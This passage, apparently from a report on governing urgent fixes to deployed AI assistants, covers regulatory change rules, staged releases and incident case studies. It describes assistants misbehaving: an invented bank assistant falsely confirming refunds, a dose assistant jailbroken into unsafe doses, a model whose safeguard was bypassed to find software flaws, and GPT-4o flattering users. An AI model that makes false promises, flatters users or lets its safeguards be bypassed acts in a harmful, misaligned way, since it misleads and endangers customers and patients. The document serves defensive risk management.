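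Almost every suggestion in the framework is something a bank "may" or "could" do, so a bank can't prove that it has complied. It can still use the list to prepare for examiners' questions. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

### Rules in the EU, the UK and Canada

The EU has the strictest approval rule, but it covers only the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must get its supervisor's permission before it makes a material change to such a model. For credit risk, Delegated Regulation 529/2014 separates material changes from smaller ones, which the bank reports before or after making them. One of its tests, as adopted in 2014, counts a change as material if it lowers the model's risk-weighted exposures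 by at least 15%. Supervisors are wary of such reductions because a model that understates risk saves the bank money. A complaints assistant doesn't calculate capital, so a bank can fix it without this permission.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, is more relevant. It has applied since January 2025 and covers a bank's information systems, with no exception for generative AI. Banks must record, test, assess and approve changes to these systems. For emergency changes, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 also requires procedures that provide adequate safeguards, and the bank must document, reassess and approve the change afterwards. The people who approve changes must be independent of those who request or make them, and the bank needs a fallback in case a change fails.

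The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023, which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, but it covers all of those banks' models. The PRA's definition of a model includes those with qualitative output, so a language model that writes to customers could count. If a bank uses a model outside its normal policy, the PRA expects it to treat this as a temporary exception and to have a formal process for approving such exceptions.

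Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published guideline E-23 in September 2025, but it does not take effect until May 2027. It will apply to insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning. Crisanto, Currat and Yong (2026) report in *When machines attack* that OSFI also issued two bulletins in 2026, one on generative and agentic AI and one on the most advanced models. Their paper comes from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks.

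| Rules | Do they cover a complaints assistant? | Can an urgent fix go live before the usual checks are complete? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | No, though they may cover a trained filter | Yes, by analogy with early use for an urgent business need | In effect, but not enforceable |
| Capital-model rules (EU) | No | No, if the change is material | Binding |
| DORA (EU) | Yes | Yes, with safeguards and with assessment and approval afterwards | Binding |
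| SS1/23 (UK) | Probably, at the banks it applies to | Yes, as a temporary exception | In effect as supervisory expectations |
| E-23 (Canada) | Probably | Likely to depend on the bank's own policy and the level of risk | Takes effect in May 2027 |

A bank that operates in several of these places could reasonably use DORA's emergency procedure in all of them, because it is binding and the most precise. The bank could also apply the limits, monitoring and disclosure in SR 26-2 between the fix's release and its later approval.

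### The 2026 dispute over patching speed

In 2026, banks had to think hard about emergency changes, though mostly to ordinary software. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave only selected organisations access. According to Crisanto and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and that over 99% of all the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched.

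A few large banks had access to Anthropic's Mythos. PYMNTS's *Banks Slash Patch Times as Anthropic’s Mythos Exposes Security Gaps* summarises a Reuters report from May, based on unnamed sources, about what they found. Mythos identified several hundred to several thousand low- to moderate-risk flaws in their systems and showed that a few minor flaws could combine into a serious one. These banks began to patch in days instead of weeks, and some expected to take systems offline more often.

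Many supervisors wanted banks to move faster. Crisanto and colleagues list calls for quicker patching from the head of Germany's financial regulator and from Japan's finance minister. A UK group of banks and authorities expected the time for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes hours. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argued for patching outside normal maintenance hours. It wanted people to treat planned downtime as a sign of responsible security and not as a failure. (CISA's three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws binds federal agencies, not banks.)

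Others feared that rushing fixes would cause failures of its own. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that faster fixes could create operational risks if testing, change management and recovery could not keep up, according to FStech's *Andrew Bailey warns frontier AI could accelerate cyber threats*. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, said in its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) that banks might have to choose between "leaving themselves exposed to significant cyber risks, or reducing the patch-testing requirements".

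To avoid outages, banks test patches before installing them, and they deal with the most dangerous flaws first. The ESRB reasoned that a sudden rise in critical flaws would therefore overload the people who do the testing. It added that AI models can turn a flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, where experts used to need days or weeks, so banks would also have less time to test each patch.

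The earlier formula for testing time shows why this is awkward. In the worked example, the best delay was 3.0 days and expected harm was 10 units. Suppose twice as many patches arrive and the testers split their time, so that k, the rate at which they find faults in each patch, falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The best delay hardly changes, at 3.2 days, but expected harm rises to about 14.5 units per patch. If faster attackers also double the harm from each day's delay, the best delay falls to about half a day and expected harm rises to 17.9 units, compared with 18 if the patch is released untested. Testing then barely reduces expected harm, so the bank would have to rely on withdrawing bad patches quickly.

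Banks may not be in such a bad position yet. Crisanto and colleagues write that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack has shrunk from weeks to minutes, but they also point out that the tests in which AI models broke into whole networks had no active defenders. UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes in its summary of a Bank of England report that such tests do not yet show reliable success against well-defended targets. Many organisations also have a more basic problem than the length of their own tests. Crisanto and colleagues cite a finding that in 2025 organisations fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws that CISA had listed, down from 38% a year earlier.

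Neither the ESRB nor Crisanto and colleagues count how many hurried patches went wrong, so the warnings about reduced testing are plausible but unverified. The ESRB also did not propose a minimum testing time. The European Central Bank asked the large banks it supervises to work out their own measures and submit action plans by 31 October.

### Why a model change is different

Some banks now patch software in days, but they have not shown that they can safely change a language model that quickly. A software company usually writes one patch for thousands of customers, and each bank mainly has to check that its own systems still run. A bank that rewrites its assistant's system prompt may be the only one using the new version, and wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage.

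The argument about faster attackers also applies less to jailbreaks, because people could already copy and paste them before Mythos existed. The ESRB's point about overload does apply, because the staff who approve software patches may also have to approve changes to AI systems. A bank that receives hundreds of urgent patches in a month should decide in advance who will review a jailbreak fix.

One episode in 2026 did involve a model's safeguards. On 12 June, a US export directive led Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and a related model. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the government was concerned that people could bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find software flaws. The government lifted the restriction on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard against that bypass. A foreign bank whose assistant ran on Fable 5 would have lost the model for 19 days, whatever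 the bank's own tests showed. Banks therefore still need contingency plans for a supplier's model, even though SR 26-2 no longer explicitly calls for them. Their contracts should support those plans.

### A complaints assistant that promises refunds

The following case is invented. A US bank with $80 billion in assets uses an assistant to answer complaints in its app. The assistant runs on a rented language model and can read a customer's transactions but can't make payments. On Monday morning, a complaints officer notices that when a customer writes that a branch manager has already agreed to a refund, the assistant confirms it.

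By eleven o'clock a tester has reproduced the false promise in 14 of 20 attempts. A search of past chats finds 40 such promises over ten days, averaging $85 each. The $3,400 total is trivial for the bank, but a customer who expects the money may overdraw their account. Customers may also be able to make the bank honor the promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about a refund.

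At noon the bank contains the flaw by changing the program around the model to send any reply about refunds, fees or compensation to a member of staff. This affects about 300 of the 2,000 chats a day, and those customers wait around two hours for an answer. Very few false promises can now reach customers, so the bank has time for two days of testing.

On Tuesday the engineers build a fix in two parts. Ordinary code stops the assistant from saying that a refund is approved unless the payment system has a record of it. A trained classifier estimates how likely every other reply is to promise money, and replies with high scores go to staff. The classifier is needed because a promise such as "we'll put this right by Friday" contains no sum for the code to check.

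A reviewer from the model risk team, who did not work on the fix, asks which legitimate replies the classifier will hold. US law gives customers who report an unauthorised electronic payment the right to an investigation, and often to a temporary credit during it. The assistant must be able to tell them this. In testing, the classifier holds 31% of these replies, because "we will credit your account while we investigate" looks much like a false promise. The reviewer refuses to approve the release. The engineers spend Wednesday writing fixed wording for these cases, and the surrounding program inserts it without using the model.

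The new version passes its tests on Thursday, and the bank releases it before validation is complete. The classifier may fall under SR 26-2 and the rest of the assistant does not, but the bank treats them as one system. Its release record has five entries:

1. **Need:** 300 customers a day are waiting for staff, and other complaints are piling up.
2. **Limits:** The assistant handles refund questions only in English and only up to $200. Staff handle the rest.
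3. **Monitoring:** Staff read 100 randomly chosen chats each working day.
4. **Disclosure:** The complaints team, the compliance department and the executive responsible for the assistant all learn that nobody has yet tested very long chats or chats in Spanish.
5. **Expiry:** If validation is not complete in 30 days, all refund questions go back to staff.

Over the next four weeks, the reviewer completes the validation with new test questions that the engineers haven't seen. The daily samples, which total 2,000 chats over 20 working days, contain no false promises. But the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 0.15%, which would mean three false promises a day. So the reviewer also compares every new complaint about a missing refund with the chat records, since a customer who never receives promised money will probably complain. The reviewer finds two false promises this way, both in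 chats of more than 30 messages. The bank starts sending long chats to staff and repeats the relevant tests.

On day 28 the reviewer approves the assistant for continued use, with the limits on long chats, Spanish and large sums still in place. The US bank enters the new version in its model inventory and closes the exception. It also pays all 42 refunds that the assistant had promised, because arguing with the customers would cost more. A bank in Frankfurt could follow the same steps, but DORA would require it to have an independent person approve the change and to complete the later assessment.

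## Getting an urgent fix through government authorisation rules

A US federal agency can't run a computer system until a senior official has signed an authorisation to operate. By signing, the official accepts the risk that remains after assessors have checked the system's security. The decision is based on the system the assessors checked, so the official may have to reconsider it if the system changes significantly.

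Suppose a federal hospital uses the dose assistant, which the software company runs as a cloud service. FedRAMP certifies such services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment, but the hospital's official still decides whether to use the assistant. Until recently, that official also had to approve most significant changes in advance. Under FedRAMP's rules for 2026, the company can make many of them before notifying the hospital.

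### How FedRAMP sorts changes

Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the company answers these questions in order:

1. Is the change significant, meaning "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system"? If not, these rules don't apply.
2. Would it move the whole service into another certification class? The classes run from A, with the least assurance, to D, with the most. Such a move needs a new assessment.
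3. Is it a routine recurring change, such as regular patching? The company doesn't have to notify anyone.
4. Is it a transformative change, which brings substantial new security risks that someone must assess in depth? The company sends its initial plans at least 30 business days before it starts, and its final plans at least 10 business days before. It reports again within five business days of finishing the change, and within five of finishing the checks on it.
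5. If none of these applies, the change is adaptive. The company gives notice within 10 business days after finishing it.

The company notifies FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service. Each notice explains the change, its category and its effect on customers, includes the impact analysis, and names the person who approved the change. The company must also keep a record of how it classified each change, in case FedRAMP asks to see it.

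A change counts as routine only if the company does that kind of work regularly. Replacing every physical firewall to fix one vulnerability would not qualify, for example.

The notice period for a transformative change is far too long for an urgent fix. If the company announced such a change on Monday 7 December 2026, it could not start the change until about 21 January 2027, allowing for federal holidays. In the earlier worked example, waiting those 45 days without containment would cause 90 units of harm, compared with 18 from releasing the fix untested.

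### The emergency rule

FedRAMP lets a provider make any significant change "during an emergency or incident" without giving notice first, even if the change is transformative. The provider must still follow its own procedures and notify FedRAMP and its customers. It must also supply the usual documents retroactively and complete an appropriate assessment after the incident. It should describe its emergency procedures in its certification package, the file that agencies use to decide whether to authorise the service.

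The rule gives no deadline for the late documents or the assessment. The company could reasonably send the documents within five business days, the ordinary limit after a transformative change, and set its own date for the assessment.

It is also unclear when the rule applies. FedRAMP (2026) does not define "emergency" and expects providers to give undefined words their plain meaning. It does define "incident", using a legal definition that includes violations of security or acceptable use policies. Someone who deliberately jailbreaks a benefits agency's assistant probably causes an incident under that definition. A nurse who truthfully types that a specialist has approved a higher dose breaks no policy, so to use the rule for the dose flaw, the company would have to call it an emergency. A risk of fatal overdoses surely fits the word's plain meaning.

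### From permission to notice

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older process. The provider first discussed the change and its security impact with the agency's authorising official. If the change was adaptive or transformative, the provider wrote a formal request and an independent assessor wrote a test plan. The provider could make the change only after the official approved both. The assessor then tested the change, and the official could accept it, or require the provider to fix the problem or undo the change. The official could agree to simpler steps for a small change, but the process had no separate route for emergencies.

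FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) argues that having to ask permission was one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their products. Separate versions are a particular problem for safety patches, because commercial customers may get a fix while agencies are still waiting for approval.

FedRAMP now has two types of certification. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans, and 20x relies mainly on measured results. They move to the new change rules on different dates.

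| Stage | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers may adopt the 2026 rules | 4 July 2026 | 4 July 2026 |
| Rules bind services seeking certification | 4 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Rules bind services that already have it | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Grace period ends | At the first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

In December 2026, a company with a Rev5 certification that hasn't adopted the new process may therefore still need the hospital's approval for an adaptive fix. It should check whether it needs that approval before it has to make such a fix.

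FedRAMP's log of changes up to mid-November lists corrections and clarifications to the 2026 rules but no overhaul of this process. On 1 December, FedRAMP announced plans to close out all remaining Rev5 certifications.

### Classifying four possible fixes

FedRAMP gives examples for each category, but none is a jailbreak fix, so the classifications below are partly or wholly inferences, as explained in the last column.

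| Fix | Likely category | When agencies hear about it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update an existing filter | Routine, if the company updates it regularly | No notice needed | Inference from FedRAMP's example of updating security signatures, the patterns that software uses to recognise known attacks |
| Edit the system prompt | Adaptive, or routine if such edits are a regular part of development | Within 10 business days afterwards, if adaptive | Inference; FedRAMP gives no similar example |
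| Swap to another model in an approved AI service | Adaptive | Within 10 business days afterwards | FedRAMP lists adding a model as adaptive if no new service receives federal data; treating a replacement the same way is an inference |
| Send questions or answers to a new outside safety service | Transformative | 30 and 10 business days beforehand, except in an emergency | FedRAMP's example is an AI capability that affects federal data in a new way, such as a new third-party service; applying it to a safety filter is an inference |

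The company's dose filter is new, so it can't be a routine update. But it runs inside the existing service and sends no data elsewhere, so it is an adaptive change at most. The company can probably release the filter as soon as it passes its tests, without using the emergency rule.

In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP warned providers not to use its examples as a checklist. It made the provider solely responsible for classifying a change and asked for decisions that were "reasonable, defensible, and documented".

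These categories reflect risks to security and privacy, so they are a poor guide to how much a change affects the assistant's answers. Swapping the model puts nearly all of the hospital's clinical evidence in doubt, yet the hospital may not hear about the swap until two weeks later. Adding an outside safety service might leave most answers unchanged, but it requires six weeks' notice because another company would receive patient data. The hospital should decide for itself how much to retest after each change.

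### What the NIST controls require

Behind FedRAMP's rules stands NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems. It also applies to systems that agencies run themselves, for which FedRAMP's notice periods don't matter. Three of its controls bear directly on an urgent fix:

- CM-3, on configuration change control, has the organisation decide which changes it controls, review and approve or reject each one with its security and privacy effects in mind, and keep records.
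- CM-4, on impact analysis, has the organisation analyse those effects before it makes the change.
- SI-2, on flaw remediation, has the organisation test software updates for effectiveness and side effects before installing them. It must then install security updates within a period that it sets itself.

FedRAMP's emergency rule removes the wait for advance notice, but CM-4 still calls for an analysis before the change. The analysis can be short in an emergency. For the dose filter, one page could state which answers it checks, what data it handles, which legitimate doses it might hold back, and how to switch it off.

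SI-2's test for side effects suits a safety patch because it covers over-refusal as well as crashes. But security teams usually apply these controls, so the agency should include a pharmacist in the review.

An October 2026 update to FedRAMP's text linked its emergency rule to another NIST control, IR-4(2). This control covers reconfiguring a system during an incident, for example by changing a firewall's filter rules. Updating a jailbreak filter is similar, although a filter that interprets language is much harder to test than a firewall rule.

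### Deadlines for the flaw itself

SI-2 lets each organisation set its own deadline for security updates. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends deadlines for reducing the risk from a flaw, based on the service's class, the likely effect on agencies, and whether attackers could reach and exploit the flaw. For the most serious flaws that attackers can reach from the internet, the recommended deadline is 12 hours in class D, two days in class C and four days in class B. These periods start when the provider finishes evaluating the flaw, and the evaluation can take two to seven days in these classes.

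These rules become mandatory for certified services on 7 December 2026, to match CISA's directive on patching. According to FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026), services that still don't follow them after 7 March 2027 will lose their certification.

FedRAMP's approach has one advantage over CISA's catalogue for jailbreaks, because it isn't limited to flaws with CVE numbers. But FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) rates a flaw's effect by whether it interrupts the service or compromises federal data, on a scale from N0 to N5, where N5 means a debilitating effect on more than one agency. The dose jailbreak doesn't interrupt the service and may leave every record intact, so a literal reading could put it at N1, for which FedRAMP recommends no specific deadline. The company should instead base its deadline on the possible injury to patients.

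A jailbreak that exposes many people's records would get a much higher rating. Providers in classes C and D should treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable flaw rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident until they reduce it to N3. They could then probably use the emergency rule before anyone exploits the flaw.

### OMB's rules for high-impact AI

The hospital also has to follow rules on how it uses AI. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks the output. OMB presumes AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for decisions about patient treatment or federal benefits, but an agency can decide otherwise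 in writing for a particular use.

The hospital's dose assistant would almost certainly count. Before using it, the hospital must test it and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the assistant reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. OMB keeps this decision about using the AI separate from the authorisation to operate, which is a security decision. An urgent fix can therefore put one decision in doubt without affecting the other.

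The duty to retest comes from the impact assessment, which must describe how the agency will reassess the system after a significant modification. OMB defines this as an update that meaningfully alters the AI's impact, "rendering prior evaluations, training, or documentation misleading". A new model would very probably qualify. The dose filter might not, because it only holds back answers that the old assistant could have given. But if nurses have been taught that every dose appears immediately, the filter makes that training misleading, and the hospital should at least correct it.

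Agencies without access to the underlying model can test it by sending it questions and studying the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and getting the results back. The hospital could therefore rerun its fixed set of dose questions without seeing the model's weights.

OMB also requires an agency to "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality" if a high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put the practices in place. An agency doesn't break the rules just by finding a jailbreak, since OMB expects agencies to monitor their systems and respond to what they find. But an agency that knew about the dose flaw and did nothing would be hard to defend. The duty applies to the AI functionality, so the hospital could switch off dosing and keep chart summaries if those still complied.

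M-25-21 has no emergency rule like FedRAMP's, but it allows waivers. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must usually publish a summary too.

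The officer could waive reassessment of an urgent fix on the grounds that waiting would endanger patients, but that argument is weak if the hospital can safely switch off dosing. A better approach is for the original impact assessment to let urgent fixes go live after a short test and require a full reassessment within, say, 30 days. The memo doesn't mention such an arrangement, but it seems to allow one, since OMB leaves the agency to set the procedure.

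### Whether later policy changed OMB's rules

M-25-21 still appears to be in force in December 2026. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace its minimum practices to a decade of advocacy that shaped the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Trump administration replaced Biden's memo but kept the requirement that agencies manage risks before they use AI.

A narrower reading of "high-impact" may matter more than a new memo. OMB's list of high-impact uses includes hiring and pre-employment screening. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, said that AI supporting applicant evaluation and quality control before job offers probably falls outside the category that needs extra risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If an agency accepts this reading,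 OMB's minimum practices don't require it to reassess a hiring assistant after a jailbreak fix, even if the fix changes how the assistant ranks applicants.

### Who bears the risk of acting first

The emergency rule prevents the most harm when a provider uses it to release a fix after a few days of testing. In the worked example with free containment, waiting out the 45-day notice period causes about 9 units of harm, compared with 18 for releasing the fix untested and 1.9 for testing it for about a week first. An agency that has contained a flaw well would therefore be better off waiting out the notice period than accepting an untested fix.

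Agencies and the people they serve bear most of the risk before the later assessment. The hospital's official accepted the risk of an assistant that has since changed, and may not know about the change for 10 business days. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, written for an earlier pilot, authorising officials were expected to take this risk into account when they authorise a service. That is reasonable if officials understand that the model itself may change, but those who think of changes as ordinary software updates may underestimate the risk.

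The late notice also makes it harder for the hospital to meet OMB's rules, which expect it to monitor for changes to the AI after deployment. For two weeks, nurses could be using a new model that the hospital has not reassessed, even though the company has followed FedRAMP's rules. The hospital can shorten this period by asking for same-day notice and running its fixed test questions every morning. If the hospital objected to a change, the older process let its official order a rollback, but the new rules give agencies no such power.

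Providers have little reason to invent emergencies. Routine and adaptive changes need no advance notice, so the emergency label saves time only for transformative changes, and the provider still has to produce all the documents. A provider that wanted to skip the notice could more easily call a transformative change adaptive, since it alone classifies the change.

FedRAMP has some ways to discourage both kinds of abuse. It can inspect a provider's records of how it classified changes, and providers must keep 12 months of notices available. If it finds a problem, it can put the provider on a corrective action plan that requires advance approval for significant changes. Providers' quarterly reports also list security incidents and the lessons learned from them, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But providers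 only have to report incidents that affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal data, so a dose jailbreak that leaked or altered no records might never be listed.

These checks work only if providers answer questions promptly. When FedRAMP tested its emergency email contacts in early 2026, 80% of providers responded, and 93% of those met the deadline, according to FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026). So about a quarter of all providers missed the deadline or never replied. In July, FedRAMP warned that providers who ignored its next test would lose their certification.

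The biggest weakness is that FedRAMP sets no deadline for the later assessment. It also sets no limit on the number of emergency changes, and there seems to be no public count of these changes or of how many go wrong. An agency can keep its own list of when each emergency change was made and when its assessment was finished. If a provider makes a second emergency change before the first has been assessed, the agency should ask why before continuing to rely on the service.

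## Releasing the fix, watching it and withdrawing it

The dose filter has passed its tests, and the software company has the approvals it needs. The company supplies 20 hospitals and could send the filter to all of them within a minute. In a staged release, it would instead send the filter to a few hospitals, watch the results, and either widen the release or withdraw the filter. Any fault the tests missed would reach fewer patients.

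Engineers often call the small first release a canary. In an example from *Canarying Releases*, Google's guide for software engineers, a new version fails on 20% of requests but handles only 5% of the traffic, so the service as a whole fails on 1%. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), together with CISA and the FBI, advised software makers to release in phases. The maker's own staff use the product first, then a limited group of customers, according to Hogan Lovells' *Security Snippets*.

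There is little evidence on how much harm canary releases prevent. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley report that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Waze was assessing its own results with ordinary software, and even by its estimate, most incidents would need other safeguards.

### From an unseen trial to every hospital

The safest way to start is to run both versions but show nurses only the old version's answers. The surrounding program sends each nurse's question to both and stores the new version's answers for comparison. If pharmacists are still confirming every dose as a containment measure, the company can compare the filter's decisions with theirs.

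An unseen trial can't show whether pharmacists will keep up with the doses the filter holds, or what nurses will do while they wait. It also becomes less realistic in long conversations, because the nurse's second question responds to an answer the new version didn't give. If the assistant can take actions, the company must block the unseen copy from taking them, or a bank customer might receive the same refund twice.

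The table gives a possible plan for the dose assistant. Each hospital has 250 sessions, or conversations, a day, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Who sees the new version | Sessions a day | What to measure | Stop limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen trial | Nobody | 5,000 | Whether the filter and the pharmacists agree on each dose | The filter passes any dose above the listed maximum, or holds more than 3% of the doses that pharmacists approve |
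| First group | 4 hospitals | 1,000 | Every dose, checked against the patient's record; waits for held doses | One dangerous dose, or more than 5% of held doses waiting over 15 minutes |
| Second group | 10 hospitals | 2,500 | One dose in five; how often nurses repeat a question or phone the pharmacy | One dangerous dose, or twice as many repeats and calls per session as at hospitals on the old version |
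| Full release | All 20 hospitals | 5,000 | A daily sample, incident reports and complaints | One dangerous dose |

The stop limits, like the pass marks for testing, should be in writing before the release starts. Google suggests choosing perhaps no more than a dozen measures and ranking them by how well they reveal problems users would notice. Limits that are too strict cause false alarms, and staff may then start ignoring alarms.

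Google also warns against comparing a service before and after a change, because something else may have changed at the same time. A flu outbreak could double the number of dose questions in a week. Comparing the first group with similar hospitals still on the old version over the same days avoids much of this problem. The first group should include night shifts and a palliative-care unit, because the faults that matter most might not appear in a quiet hospital without either.

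Even a limit of one dangerous dose can give a false alarm. If the old version makes some unrelated dangerous mistake once in 5,000 sessions, the first group has an 18% chance of seeing one in a day even if the fix is perfect. When the limit is reached, the company should therefore stop adding hospitals, have a pharmacist check every dose, and give the same question to the old version several times. If only the new version makes the mistake, the company should withdraw the fix.

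### What 1,000 sessions can reveal

Suppose that the new dose fields sometimes lead the model to ignore the patient's kidney function, and that this affects 1 in 500 sessions. The chance that it happens at least once in the first group's 1,000 sessions is

1 − (1 − 1/500)^1,000 ≈ 0.86.

The company would need about 1,500 sessions to raise this to 95%.

The filter won't hold a wrong dose that is below the listed maximum, so someone also has to recognise the fault. A pharmacist who opens the patient's record would notice it. If pharmacists check only one session in four, the chance of catching the fault falls from 86% to 39%. If nobody checks, the company may complete the stage without learning of the fault.

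AI developers have missed faults in this way. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation of why it was slow to find several bugs in 2025. Its tests missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A software company may face similar limits with patient records, so hospital pharmacists are better placed to do the checking.

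Long testing before release can also miss a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system prompt line telling its programming assistant to keep answers short. The line passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic released it on 16 April 2026. After users complained, the company ran broader tests. Scores fell 3% on one of them, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

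Two other changes since early March had made the assistant worse. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline. Google strongly advises releasing only one canary at a time, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. A company rolling out an urgent fix should postpone its other updates.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

While four hospitals try the fix, nurses at the other 16 still use the flawed version. Whether the trial is worth this delay depends mainly on how much harm the flaw is doing.

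Suppose the tested fix has a 5% chance of containing the kidney fault, and each faulty answer does one unit of harm. If all 20 hospitals get the fix at once and someone notices the fault after a day, there will be about 10 faulty answers. If four hospitals get it first, there will be about two. There is a 14% chance that the fault doesn't appear in those four hospitals, in which case a full release the next day adds another 10. If the fault exists, staging therefore reduces the average from 10 faulty answers to about 3.4. Since the fault has a 5% chance of existing, staging prevents about 0.33 units of harm on average.

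The extra day also leaves 80% of the sessions on the old version. In the earlier example, the uncontained flaw did 2 units of harm a day, so the delay would add 1.6 units, far more than it prevents. If containment removes 90% of the harm with no downside, the delay adds only 0.16 units and staging is worthwhile. The delay adds as much harm as it prevents when the flaw is doing about 0.42 units of harm a day.

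During a live attack, the company can shorten the first stage instead of dropping it. One hour at four hospitals gives about 42 sessions. Those sessions will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one in ten, such as a filter that holds far too many doses, but they have only an 8% chance of revealing the kidney fault. The company can then release the fix everywhere and have pharmacists keep checking samples for the rarer faults.

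### CrowdStrike's update that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on each customer's computers. Before July 2024, it released new versions in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But as CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains, the company did not stage its "Rapid Response Content", the files that specify which signs of attack the software looks for. It designed these files so that it could respond to new threats quickly, and regarded them as configuration data, not code.

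On 19 July, one of these files crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file made the program check a 21st value when the program had only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the program had never tried to read it. The software that checked new files was also written for 21 values, so it passed the file. CrowdStrike also relied on the success of four earlier releases of the same type.

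CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes. It affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). It took ten days to bring about 99% of the affected program's installations back online. Because the computers crashed soon after receiving the file, releasing it to a small group first would probably have revealed the fault within minutes. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them.

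An AI company could easily make the same mistake with a system prompt or a list of blocked phrases, because both can look like minor settings. The company can shorten the release stages for an urgent fix, but it shouldn't have a separate route that skips them.

### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital released its software in stages, but nobody checked that the release was complete. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stock trading, reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

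On 27 July 2012, Knight began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market, but a technician missed one. That server still had the code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched on that function. When marked orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started the old function and kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold.

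Knight made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old function, but Knight hadn't set these up as alerts and nobody acted on them.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Incoming orders still carried the marker, so the old function started on those servers too. The staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect from the market. The SEC found that "a simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the losses.

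A rollback of the dose assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose engineers restore the old system prompt but leave the new filter in place. The model no longer fills in the separate dose fields, so the filter can't read the doses and sends them all to the pharmacists. If the engineers also remove the filter but forget that pharmacists have stopped confirming every dose, the jailbreak returns with nothing to stop it. Engineers should restore a complete combination they have tested, and switch off dosing first if they don't yet understand the fault.

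### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small group of users, and the results were good. But the update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released it anyway.

Expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Standard test results looked good, and ratings, patterns of use and other measures from the small trial suggested that users liked the new version. OpenAI decided that these results outweighed the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

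OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

People often enjoy being agreed with, so their ratings were a poor way to detect this fault. Nurses might likewise prefer a dose assistant that never holds a dose. The company needs to measure the harm directly, and it should also let an experienced tester pause a release without numerical evidence. Pausing for a few hours to read more answers does little harm if containment is working.

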